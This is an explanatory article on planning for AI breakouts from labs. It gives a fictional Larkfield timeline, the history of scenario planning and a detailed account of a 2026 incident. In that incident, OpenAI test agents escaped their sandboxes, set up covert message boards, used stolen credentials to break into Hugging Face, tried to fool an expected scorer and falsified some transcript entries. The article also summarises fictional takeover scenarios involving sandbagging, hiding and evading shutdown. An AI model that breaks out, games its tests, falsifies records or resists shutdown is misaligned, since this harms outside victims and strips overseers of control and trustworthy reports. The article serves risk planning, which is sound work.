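# Scenario planning for an AI breakout from a lab and the events that would follow

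## What a breakout scenario is and what planners use it for

A breakout scenario is a dated, step-by-step fictional account of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that escapes its developer's control, and of what the developer, other companies and governments do next. Planners write these accounts to find weak points in detection and response before a real breakout happens. The example below is far shorter than a planner would need, and its company, Larkfield, is fictional.

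- 3 March 2027. Larkfield, an AI developer, starts testing a new model on very hard software tasks, using computers with no connection to the internet.
- 5 March. The model cannot solve one of the tasks. It finds a way onto the internet that Larkfield's engineers did not know about, and starts looking for the answer there.
- 6 March. It enters a server at a medical billing firm and begins storing its notes on it.
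- 9 March. An administrator at the billing firm notices odd traffic, assumes a criminal gang, and tells the police.
- 12 March. A Larkfield engineer, reading old logs, recognises the billing firm's address. The company stops the test within the hour.
- 13 March. Investigators discover that a very large file left Larkfield's network on 8 March. Nobody can yet say what was in it.

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Any computer with the file and enough of the right chips can run the model, whoever owns the computer. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take a series of actions on computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes working "with little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent. With so little oversight,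 a week can pass at Larkfield before anyone checks on the agent.

Larkfield ran its agent in a test environment, or sandbox, which is an isolated computer system where a developer can see what a model does without exposing anything else to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that limit what code a model can run and can keep its actions from reaching anything outside.

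A model is misaligned when it pursues an aim, or uses means, that its developer did not intend, whether or not it is malicious. Larkfield's agent was trying to answer a test question, as Larkfield had asked, but it did so by means Larkfield had not intended. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) likewise attributed their behaviour to "a rather narrow testing goal".

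The breakout itself begins on 5 March, when the agent first acts outside the limits its developer set, on systems it has no permission to access. Larkfield recognises this on 12 March, so the detection lag is seven days. The billing firm's administrator noticed something on 9 March but took it for ordinary crime. That was a failure of attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an attack. Stopping the test is containment. 13 March is a branch point because later events differ greatly depending on whether the file held old test logs or the weights.

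### Two kinds of breakout

People use the word "escape" for both of those endings, and they shouldn't.

Suppose the file held logs. Then the agent reached outside systems while its weights stayed on Larkfield's servers. For every action at the billing firm, the model ran on Larkfield's machines, where it read what its tools returned, then computed and sent the next command. The billing firm's server held some notes but ran no part of the model, so once Larkfield stops the run, the model sends no more commands. OpenAI used this option in July 2026, when it stopped the test runs and, as it later reported, deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved.

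Stopping the run doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Passwords it copied still work until their owners change them, and an ordinary program it left on somebody else's machine keeps running until an administrator deletes it. Unlike the agent, though, that program can only repeat its instructions and can't respond to the people trying to remove it.

Now suppose the file held the model's weights. Copying weights or data out of a developer's systems is called exfiltration. After it happens, Larkfield can shut down and delete its own copies of the model but not one running elsewhere, and whoever controls that one can copy it again. *The future of AI*, a set of fictional futures from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a company that publishes the weights of a powerful model. Outsiders remove the model's safeguards and attacks follow, but by then the weights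 are public and "there's no way to take them back". That company released its weights on purpose, but weights that leave by accident are no easier to recall.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a later stage of the problem, which it calls rogue replication. An agent copies itself, secures computing power and evades shutdown, until there is a self-sustaining population of rogue agents, which keep running without their operator's permission or control. No party has the authority to shut down all of them, but their actions remain attributable to the organisation that first deployed them.

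A leading model needs many expensive chips, and police who find the building that houses them can cut the power to that copy, so "unstoppable" would still be too strong. But nobody can end the episode with one decision or prove afterwards that no copy is left.

Both kinds of breakout differ from loss of control, a state in which people cannot reliably stop or correct an AI system, or can do so only by accepting large losses. Writers disagree about how bad things must get before the term applies. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared published definitions and found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery, while the 2025 Singapore Consensus uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". They proposed grading events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt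 the harm. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and their example is human extinction.

The Larkfield affair is probably a deviation on that scale if the file held logs. If it held weights, persistence jumps immediately, and severity depends on what the copies do next. People can also lose control of AI without a breakout. In the bleakest of CFG's endings, people have given AI systems so large a part in running the world that the systems don't need to escape from a lab before turning on them in 2032.

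Breakout scenarios are set in a lab mostly because of what an agent can reach there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats access, the channels through which a system can affect the world, as one of the factors that decide how likely and how severe a loss of control is. An agent doing research inside an AI company might have an opportunity to copy out a model's weights, which a customer service chatbot does not. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment" risk from agents that developers use internally.

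### Scenario, forecast and threat model

A breakout scenario describes one possible course of events, though readers easily mistake it for a prediction. In *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described scenarios as attempts to set out in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation, and he denied that they were predictive devices. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a US government report on climate research, defines a scenario by its purpose, as a description of potential future conditions that helps people make decisions under uncertainty. Neither definition requires a scenario's author to think the events likely.

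A forecast is a claim about likelihood. "There is a 10 percent chance that some developer loses a copy of its weights to its own agent before 2029" is a forecast (with a made-up number), and in 2029 anyone can check it against what happened. The Larkfield story is not a forecast, and it would be a poor one, because adding detail makes a story less probable even as it makes it more vivid. If each of its six entries were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of the whole sequence would be 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent, and lower still if the dates also had to be right.

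A threat model is an account of who could cause which harm, and how. For Larkfield, it might be that an agent with strong hacking skills, stuck on a test it cannot pass, breaks into outside firms to find the answer. The threat model leaves out specifics such as dates or an administrator at a billing firm. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several threat models with more drastic outcomes. In one, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2022, ordinary training methods produce a model that fakes good behaviour until its developers trust and deploy it, and that later seizes power to control its own rewards permanently. A writer could build dozens of scenarios on that mechanism, with different companies, dates and endings, and a forecaster could estimate its probability without writing any of them.

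Planners can develop scenarios without forecasting how likely they are. Stix and colleagues plotted twelve loss-of-control scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, but did not estimate their likelihood. That choice is defensible, though a reader who must divide a budget among dangers will still want likelihood estimates from another source.

### From nuclear war to oil

A profile in the management magazine strategy+business traces scenario planning to the late 1940s, when Kahn, then a young analyst at the American defence research organisation RAND, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Planners had almost no history of nuclear war to study. One use Kahn later listed for scenarios was as artificial "case histories" where actual examples were scarce.

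The idea spread to companies through the oil firm Royal Dutch Shell. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, the Shell planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland joined a 1967 exercise about the year 2000 that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. Shell planned by forecast at the time, and Wack came to distrust forecasts because they are so often right. They rest on the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail at turning points, when a company most needs them. Wack's *Scenarios* (1985) gives the example of US output in 1982, which fell by 1.8 percent after the median of five prominent forecasts in mid-1981 had put growth at 2.1 percent.

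Shell's early scenarios failed because they combined obvious uncertainties, such as high or low growth, into tidy alternatives that gave managers nothing to act on. Wack's team then went through the oil-producing countries one by one, asking what each would want to do. No country had both ample reserves and an ample capacity to spend the revenue, so the states with the most oil to sell had good reason to leave some of it in the ground. In September 1972 the team showed top management a family of scenarios with a supply disruption in 1975; the actual disruption came in the autumn of 1973.

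The team also wrote scenarios in which the disruption never happened, to show what that would require. One depended on three miracles, the first in exploration. Shell's staff estimated that each oil province had a 30 percent chance of yielding the necessary reserves, but that the chance of all of them doing so was very small.

*Ghost in a Shell* treats Shell's claimed foresight as partly myth, and mentions a BP study that also foresaw producers constraining supply. It argues that Shell also used the scenarios to influence Western governments, alerting them to the threat from the oil producers' cartel. Even inside Shell, by Wack's own account, no more than a third of the critical decision centres really acted on the 1972 scenarios.

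Shell also changed the form of scenarios. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, points out that Kahn's scenario was a sequence of events running from the present into the future, whereas Wack at Shell and Ian Wilson at General Electric described alternative end states, regardless of the steps leading to them. Wilson's team attached rough probabilities to its scenarios and Wack's did not, so the distinction between scenario and forecast was never entirely clear. Breakout scenarios return to Kahn's form because most of what a responder needs to know is the order of steps and the time between them, which a description of the world in 2030 leaves out.

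### What the scenarios are for

Some writers want to persuade people that the danger is real, so they need the reader to accept every step. Kahn advised starting from a reasonable version of the present and having decision-makers behave as the audience believes such people behave. He also warned against keeping only to the most conventional course of events, since history doesn't. A writer putting the Larkfield story before a minister can now cite a real precedent for the entries of 5 and 6 March, but has to argue separately for the file leaving on 8 March.

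A scenario can also do the most damage when it is used to persuade. Kahn conceded that scenarios may do "little or nothing" for the possibilities they leave out, and a minister frightened by Larkfield may fund defences only against Larkfield. Stix and colleagues worry about people "crying wolf" over events that fall well short of loss of control. Shell's example suggests also asking what a scenario's author stands to gain. Like Shell, an AI company that writes a breakout scenario has interests in how governments respond to it.

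A scenario used to find gaps in defences need not be likely or gripping, but it must be specific about who could see what, and when. Kahn argued that analysts who stay abstract skip the details because no particular set seems worth the trouble, even though working through a few arbitrary cases would help them. The Larkfield dates are arbitrary, but they still raise questions. 6 March 2027 is a Saturday, so planners can ask whether anyone at Larkfield reads the logs at weekends. They can also ask whether a police report about a billing firm would ever reach somebody who might suspect an AI agent, and who at Larkfield may stop a test without asking a superior.

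None of those questions depends on how the agent got onto the internet. "It found a way" is enough for a planner testing the response, and a fuller account would mainly help people who want to repeat the escape. Detail also takes work. When Shell tried four scenarios in France, Wack's team realised that writing each as fully as a normal plan would almost quadruple the work. It makes sense to concentrate the detail where a defence has to work and use the time saved to write more scenarios, because each scenario tests only one path. CFG wrote five, each with two endings and a list of assumptions, so that policymakers could test the same policy against all of them.

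Finally, planners use scenarios to rehearse decisions, usually in a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which people play officials or company staff and respond to a scenario that the organisers reveal in stages. RAND, where Kahn started, now runs exercises of this kind about AI. The Larkfield list would be useless for such an exercise as it stands, because it gives too much away. Anyone reading the entry for 9 March already knows that there is no criminal gang, but a player in the role of the police must not know this. The organisers would have to withhold whatever the responders would not have known, and stop the text before each decision, at a point where the players have more than one defensible choice and every choice has a drawback.

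An exercise might therefore start on the morning of 12 March, after an engineer has recognised an address in a log. The players don't know about the large file. They have to decide whether to stop one test or every test the company is running, and whether to ring the billing firm before they are sure.

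## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026

OpenAI's staff had to make both of those decisions in practice in the summer of 2026. Agents that the company was training or testing had been getting onto the internet without permission, on and off, since May. In July, about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI took another week to work out that the agents were its own.

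OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest chronology, but outsiders have checked only part of it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied what the agents did and wrote in the second week of July. Their investigation was not meant to confirm OpenAI's account of its own response.

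The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To pass, an agent must retrieve hidden data, called a flag, from the software it is attacking. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests so that it could measure the models' full ability, and it relied on the test environment to contain the agents. The environment had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software packages from an internal service. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another shared this service.

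### May and June: people saw the signs

The first escape attempts came during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent attacked the package service to get out, but failed. On 12 May another agent, missing a protein database file, left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day other agents were finding notes like this and adding their own, using the package service as a message board, which OpenAI had not set it up to be.

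On 26 May, agents that had not been given internet access got onto the internet for the first time. The same day, other agents, whose training run allowed some web access, used leaked credentials to create things on Hugging Face under other people's accounts. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that these agents hijacked accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities nearly two months before the main attack in July. OpenAI has found no evidence that this episode led to the July attack.

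Around this time, a team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI now concedes that such signals could have triggered an earlier response.

A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders correctly traced the activity to the ExploitGym run, whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

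OpenAI has not published their reasons. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert from inside one looks like a sign that the test is working. Larkfield's engineers would have the same excuse. This would mean that staff have the most practice at ignoring alarms in the runs most likely to produce a breakout.

### 4 to 8 July: a repair that lasted two days

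The agents continued for another week, until late on 4 July their traffic overloaded the package service and it went down. Responders handling the outage on 5 July found an administrator account that no employee had created, along with other signs that somebody had taken over the service. They took the service offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials.

According to OpenAI, the on-call responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it or see why it mattered.

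OpenAI treated the problem as a software flaw. On 5 and 6 July it fixed the weakness, told the vendor about it, removed the credential that the agents shared and started a fresh copy of the service. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), less than 47 hours after the new copy came online, agents reached the public internet again. By that evening they had a new message board.

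The repair failed partly because the service had other, undiscovered flaws, and partly because the agents had learned habits that wiping the old message board did not remove. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the agents during the weeks when the board and the route to the internet were open. When the company reviewed its training records, it found that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and improvising ways to talk to each other.

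### 9 to 13 July: the break-in at Hugging Face

On 9 July the agents took over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. The next day one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board for the others.

At 04:38 on 11 July, a Hugging Face server first leaked internal data, including credentials. At 16:07, an agent ran its own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. They then downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, by the count in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It estimated that the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days.

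The attack had weakened considerably before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they think an outside process killed the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. Activity was already well down when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Because the attack's length of two and a half days depended partly on this unexplained stop, it is a poor basis for estimating how long such an attack would normally last.

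### 13 to 21 July: the victim found it first

Hugging Face uses AI models to sort through its security data, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits that system with flagging the break-in. The security vendor Anzenna says the system connected the scattered signals into a picture of an attack but failed to raise the alert's priority, so the alert never reached the on-call staff. The two accounts are compatible. Hugging Face's own list of improvements includes getting a serious alert to a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", and the intruders had moved through its systems over a weekend.

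The company then had more than 17,000 recorded events to read. It first tried commercial AI models, which refused to help because a request full of real attack commands looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or an investigator. Its staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own computers and finished in hours what they estimated would usually take days. No published breakdown shows how much time they lost to refusals, but planners should allow for some.

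On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. It also reported the matter to law enforcement but did not name the agencies, so its statement does not confirm claims that it went to the FBI. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. Its best guesses were that somebody had tricked a commercial model into misbehaving or was running an open model without restrictions. Both guesses reasonably but wrongly assumed a human attacker.

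OpenAI read the announcement and got in touch on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether any of its own data had been affected.

Two days later, at 12:03 on 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about a separate set of runs, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model and had found key material that the earlier agents had left behind, so they gained administrator rights without repeating the earlier work. Over the next five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of the machine hosting their container and created another administrator account for themselves. One agent solved its assigned test task at 17:34, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

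On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They called Hugging Face, this time as investigators. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in to its systems, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the intruders, told Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July.

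OpenAI's first announcement stated that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This fairly describes what happened on 19 July, but readers could easily take it to mean, wrongly, that OpenAI had spotted the attack on Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the incident. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have discovered the attack on its own, since the alert that led to the discovery came from a different attack. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, though The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* could not establish whether his company would withdraw its complaint.

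### 20 to 29 July: finding every copy

It took an afternoon to stop one test, but until the end of the month to stop the model. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also blocked ExploitGym from running.

By 23 July OpenAI's teams had reported that every workload on the research model's family was shut down, and had locked away the weights. On 25 July the company ended all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model from some stage of its training) still running at low traffic. The report of a complete shutdown had been wrong for six days, even though the company was working on its own premises with full access to its own records.

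Nothing published indicates that any model weights left OpenAI. The agents took a good deal from other people's systems and copied at least one signing key from OpenAI to an external site, but OpenAI's lists of what they took do not include weights. The company has not expressly ruled out that weights left, and the extent of the security compromise was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' work. On the evidence so far, the July incident was the kind of breakout that ends when the developer stops the run, though planners can't treat it as established that the weights stayed.

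### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI said on 21 July that they were seeking the test's solutions, and its technical report still describes them as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found something odder.

Within hours of setting up the July message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also read the record of their actions to check whether they had obtained the flag by the intended route. Although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, the agents spent the next several days trying to fool the one they expected. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how that check worked.

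The attacks began with broken tasks. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 (22 percent) have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own testing, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had nothing to do except look for a way around it. OpenAI had also trained the research model behind about 95 percent of the attackers to persist and to work with other agents. The other attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells to the public.

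About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. Many of them wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided against deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials.

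Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Every destructive command it sent to the company's cloud systems ran in a mode that only simulates the result. This restraint probably spared Hugging Face a good deal of damage. But one agent acted dishonestly when it proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding, inaccurate description.

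The agents also worked on each other's behalf, which matters more for a response than their politeness does. When the agent that had founded the board was running short of budget, it condensed its notes and passed them to a newcomer with the same task and far more time left. The newcomer later directed hundreds of other agents. Agents near the end of their runs volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests but would teach the others something useful. One coordinator approved such an experiment on condition that the volunteer "accept permadeath". An engineer at Larkfield deciding whether to stop one run or all of them should assume that the project will survive the loss of any single agent.

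### How far the outside investigation can be trusted

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI limited them to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not check the signs in May, the alert of 27 June or the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, so OpenAI is the only source for the missed warnings. Its account is probably not too flattering, since it embarrasses the company, but it may be incomplete.

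They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and supplied a much broader set after they pointed out the gap in coverage. To check coverage, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

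Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and there was too much text for any human to read in full, so the investigators used AI agents for most of the reading. This took about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about one in twenty of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

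The message count is fairly reliable because it comes from the board itself. The account of motives is less reliable because it depends on labels assigned by AI reviewers, which the investigators had no time to go through in detail. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, the reviewers labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' work, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several labels.

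They also disclose pressures on themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important without disclosing the removal. They admit they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, in which the record showed an agent doing one thing while it did another. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report, which maintains that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The falsified entries were small trials meant for the automated scorer, and the agents showed little interest in fooling people. Still, responders reconstruct a breakout from records like these, so planners do better to assume that an agent can alter some of them.

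### Beyond the one incident

OpenAI calls the July events an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Each of these looks fairly ordinary on its own. On 28 July OpenAI reported that its agents had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more accounts in unrelated tests, though it had found nothing else as severe. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had generally tended to set up their own message boards since at least May.

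Other developers' agents have done this too. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. They also cite an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. These reports don't show that break-ins on the scale of July's are common, but they make it hard to attribute the behaviour entirely to one badly trained model.

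### Lags a planner can use

The chronology is detailed enough to measure several delays, and they differ by a factor of more than 200.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised internet access, 26 May | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack, 20 July | 55 days |
| First security alert about the test, 27 June | The same link, 20 July | 23 days |
| Internet access after the repair, 8 July | The same link, 20 July | 12 days |
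| Hugging Face's public disclosure, 16 July | The same link, 20 July | 4 days |
| First internal data out of a Hugging Face server, 11 July | Last agent action that Hugging Face recovered, 13 July | about 58 hours |
| OpenAI's alert, 12:03 on 19 July | Responders begin stopping the runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI links its agents to the attack, 20 July | Shutdown of the last known checkpoint, 29 July | 9 days |

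Scenario writers are more likely to use, and misuse, the 55-day figure than any other. It measures how long attribution took. Detection was quick, because a team at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access at about the time it started, and responders understood a good part of the problem on 27 June. But people who had seen something did not pass it on, or did not think it serious enough to stop a test. A scenario in which the developer sees nothing for 55 days would lead readers to buy better sensors instead of addressing that problem. In the Larkfield story, an engineer discovers the breakout in old logs a week late. The story would be closer to the record if the engineer noticed on the first day but did no more than mention it to a colleague.

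It also helped that the first victim to raise the alarm was Hugging Face, an AI company with its own detection models and enough computing power to run a large model for the investigation. Larkfield's billing firm has neither. The owners of the smaller accounts that the agents used had to learn of it from someone else, and OpenAI was still notifying service owners in late July.

All these times come from agents that made little effort to hide from human responders. They flooded a service until it crashed and ran their operation through public websites. An agent that tried to stay unnoticed should take longer to find. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered yet. For both reasons, I would treat 12 and 55 days as closer to a minimum than to an average.

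Four of these events fell on weekends. The 27 June alert came on a Saturday, the package service went down late on Saturday 4 July (a public holiday in the United States), the break-in at Hugging Face began on Saturday 11 July, and OpenAI's second alert came on a Sunday. Four dates are too few to prove a pattern, but agents keep working through weekends, when most of the people who might stop them are off. A scenario in which the first alert comes on a Tuesday morning gives the responders an advantage that neither company had.

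## How published breakout scenarios unfold, and where they differ

Breakouts in fiction also tend to begin at night or on a weekend. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, a model gets out while the researcher who started the run is asleep after an evening of drinking in San Francisco. In Gabriel Mukobi's *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* (2023), a model leaves Google DeepMind over the last weekend before Christmas.

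Both belong to a group of seven scenarios, published between 2022 and 2025, that follow dangerous AI systems to some kind of ending. The scenarios have very little in common after the first day. Humanity lasts about a month in Gwern's story. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) spans about twenty years, and its escaped agents are hardly more than a nuisance.

### Over within weeks

In Gwern's story, a model called HQU comes out of an experiment at a fictional company, MoogleBook, in which computers invent their own learning methods. The story gives days of the week but no calendar year.

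- First night. HQU starts to represent itself as an agent whose reward is a number on a computer. It has read stories about "Clippy", an AI that seizes the world to secure its reward, and begins to suspect that it is Clippy. It copies itself to an outside server, and no alarm goes off.
- Friday and Saturday. Now calling itself Clippy, it steals cryptocurrency and spends the money on cloud computing. Traders notice the theft but not the thief.
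- Sunday. It takes over about a billion ordinary devices.
- Monday. It turns people against each other online. A heavily supervised AI at a government laboratory recognises the danger and tells its overseers to hit the emergency button. The managers have no authority to do that, so they run the analysis again, and an attack destroys the machine before they finish.
- Wednesday. Analysts take one infected device apart, and a few people understand that an AI is loose.
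- Thursday and Friday. Network operators shut down large parts of the internet. Companies that obey the order go dark and the world falls into recession, while most of Clippy's machines keep running. Clippy finishes training a far more capable successor.
- Within the month. It kills everyone.

Detection takes about five days, close to Larkfield's seven. Like Larkfield's billing firm, the traders see a crime and wrongly assume people are behind it, since they have no reason to suspect an AI.

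In Mukobi's story, an expert briefs the head of a new federal institute in January 2025. The expert says that a new training method started to work a year earlier, that hackers stole one of OpenAI's models in July 2024, and that DeepMind had automated about half of its AI research by August. By December, DeepMind's research was moving at dozens of times the human pace.

In one scenario, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's real-life chief executive, announces on 26 December that the company's most advanced model has escaped and is running in at least seven Google data centres without authorisation. Within days there are reports of fraud, threats that force people to deliver raw materials, and attacks on infrastructure. Some people riot and others worship the model, which calls itself ALICE. About a week after the announcement, the president creates a body to deal with it. In the last scene, roughly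 a week after that, ALICE telephones the White House with demands that are never disclosed.

### Hiding first

In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), a model called U3 escapes without anyone noticing. Its developer, OpenEye, trains it in the first half of 2025, and by October U3 writes almost all of the company's code. U3 gives a copy of itself to foreign spies and also copies itself onto the internet from a poorly secured cloud server. The outside copies work with the U3 still inside OpenEye, which keeps improving using the company's chips.

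U3 then tricks scientists into helping with weapons research and stirs up a conflict between the United States and China. In June 2026 it releases engineered diseases, having already protected criminal groups and cults that it can steer. These groups help it rebuild industry faster than the other survivors can. U3 offers the other survivors medicine and crops in return for surrender, and it wins by the end of 2026.

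Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story in the middle part of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The story gives no calendar dates, but SuperSummary's study guide places its opening in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model, Sable. Sable hides its intentions, escapes unnoticed and builds up money, computing power and human helpers. An engineered disease then leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. Sable becomes far more intelligent than any human only near the end, and everybody dies.

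### The agent that stays where it is

Agent-4, the main AI in *AI 2027* (2025), never breaks out. The scenario, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month.

In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of an earlier model, Agent-2. In August a small group of officials starts planning for a rogue AI. They mainly fear that one will escape and ally with a foreign adversary, so they and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres.

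In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-4 arrives in September, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 is misaligned and knows it, but it has no reason to leave because OpenBrain is going to let it design the next model, Agent-5, which it intends to make loyal to itself.

An older model, Agent-3, catches Agent-4 when testers add random noise to Agent-4 and it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been using part of its ability to do that work badly. In October an employee leaks a memo about this to the press. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario splits in two at this decision.

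In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. Agent-4 finishes Agent-5 in November, and within months Agent-5 is advising most senior government officials. In 2029, Agent-5 makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, which the humans take for a peace treaty. In mid-2030, the two systems' joint successor kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and people stay in control.

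The slowdown ending assumes that Agent-4 lets this happen, an assumption that two later scenarios drop. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Agent-4 foresees its own shutdown. It treats copying out its weights as a last resort, because it would then have few chips, no excuse if caught and no powerful allies. Instead, it lets the next Chinese theft succeed and forms an alliance with the AI that already more or less runs the Chinese lab. In late October 2027, weeks after Agent-4 gets away, the US president orders every American copy shut down. On 5 November, Agent-4 arranges for its weights to appear all over the internet, then offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries.

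The other is *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), which departs from the original scenario in mid-2026. Somebody publishes the weights of a model that can keep itself running, and people release copies with instructions to make money or spy, or simply to see what happens. By November there are about 100,000 of them. Agent-2 joins them in 2027 after a cloud provider or one of its employees discovers what a strange customer is, takes the weights and sells them. A pandemic follows in August. In October Agent-4 learns that a safer model will replace it and escapes, and people notice. The United States and China respond by building a trustworthy superintelligence together and introducing secure chips that rogue agents can't use. In early 2028 Agent-5, which Agent-4 has built since, accepts a settlement giving it territory in space.

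### A leak that nobody dies of

Hammond's timeline, which the Foundation for American Innovation republished, covers the escape in one paragraph. Between 2024 and 2027, several weak agents leak onto the internet and infect computers, much as the Morris worm did in 1988. They can't destroy the world, but governments rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications, online platforms demand proof that users are human, and the internet begins to split into national networks.

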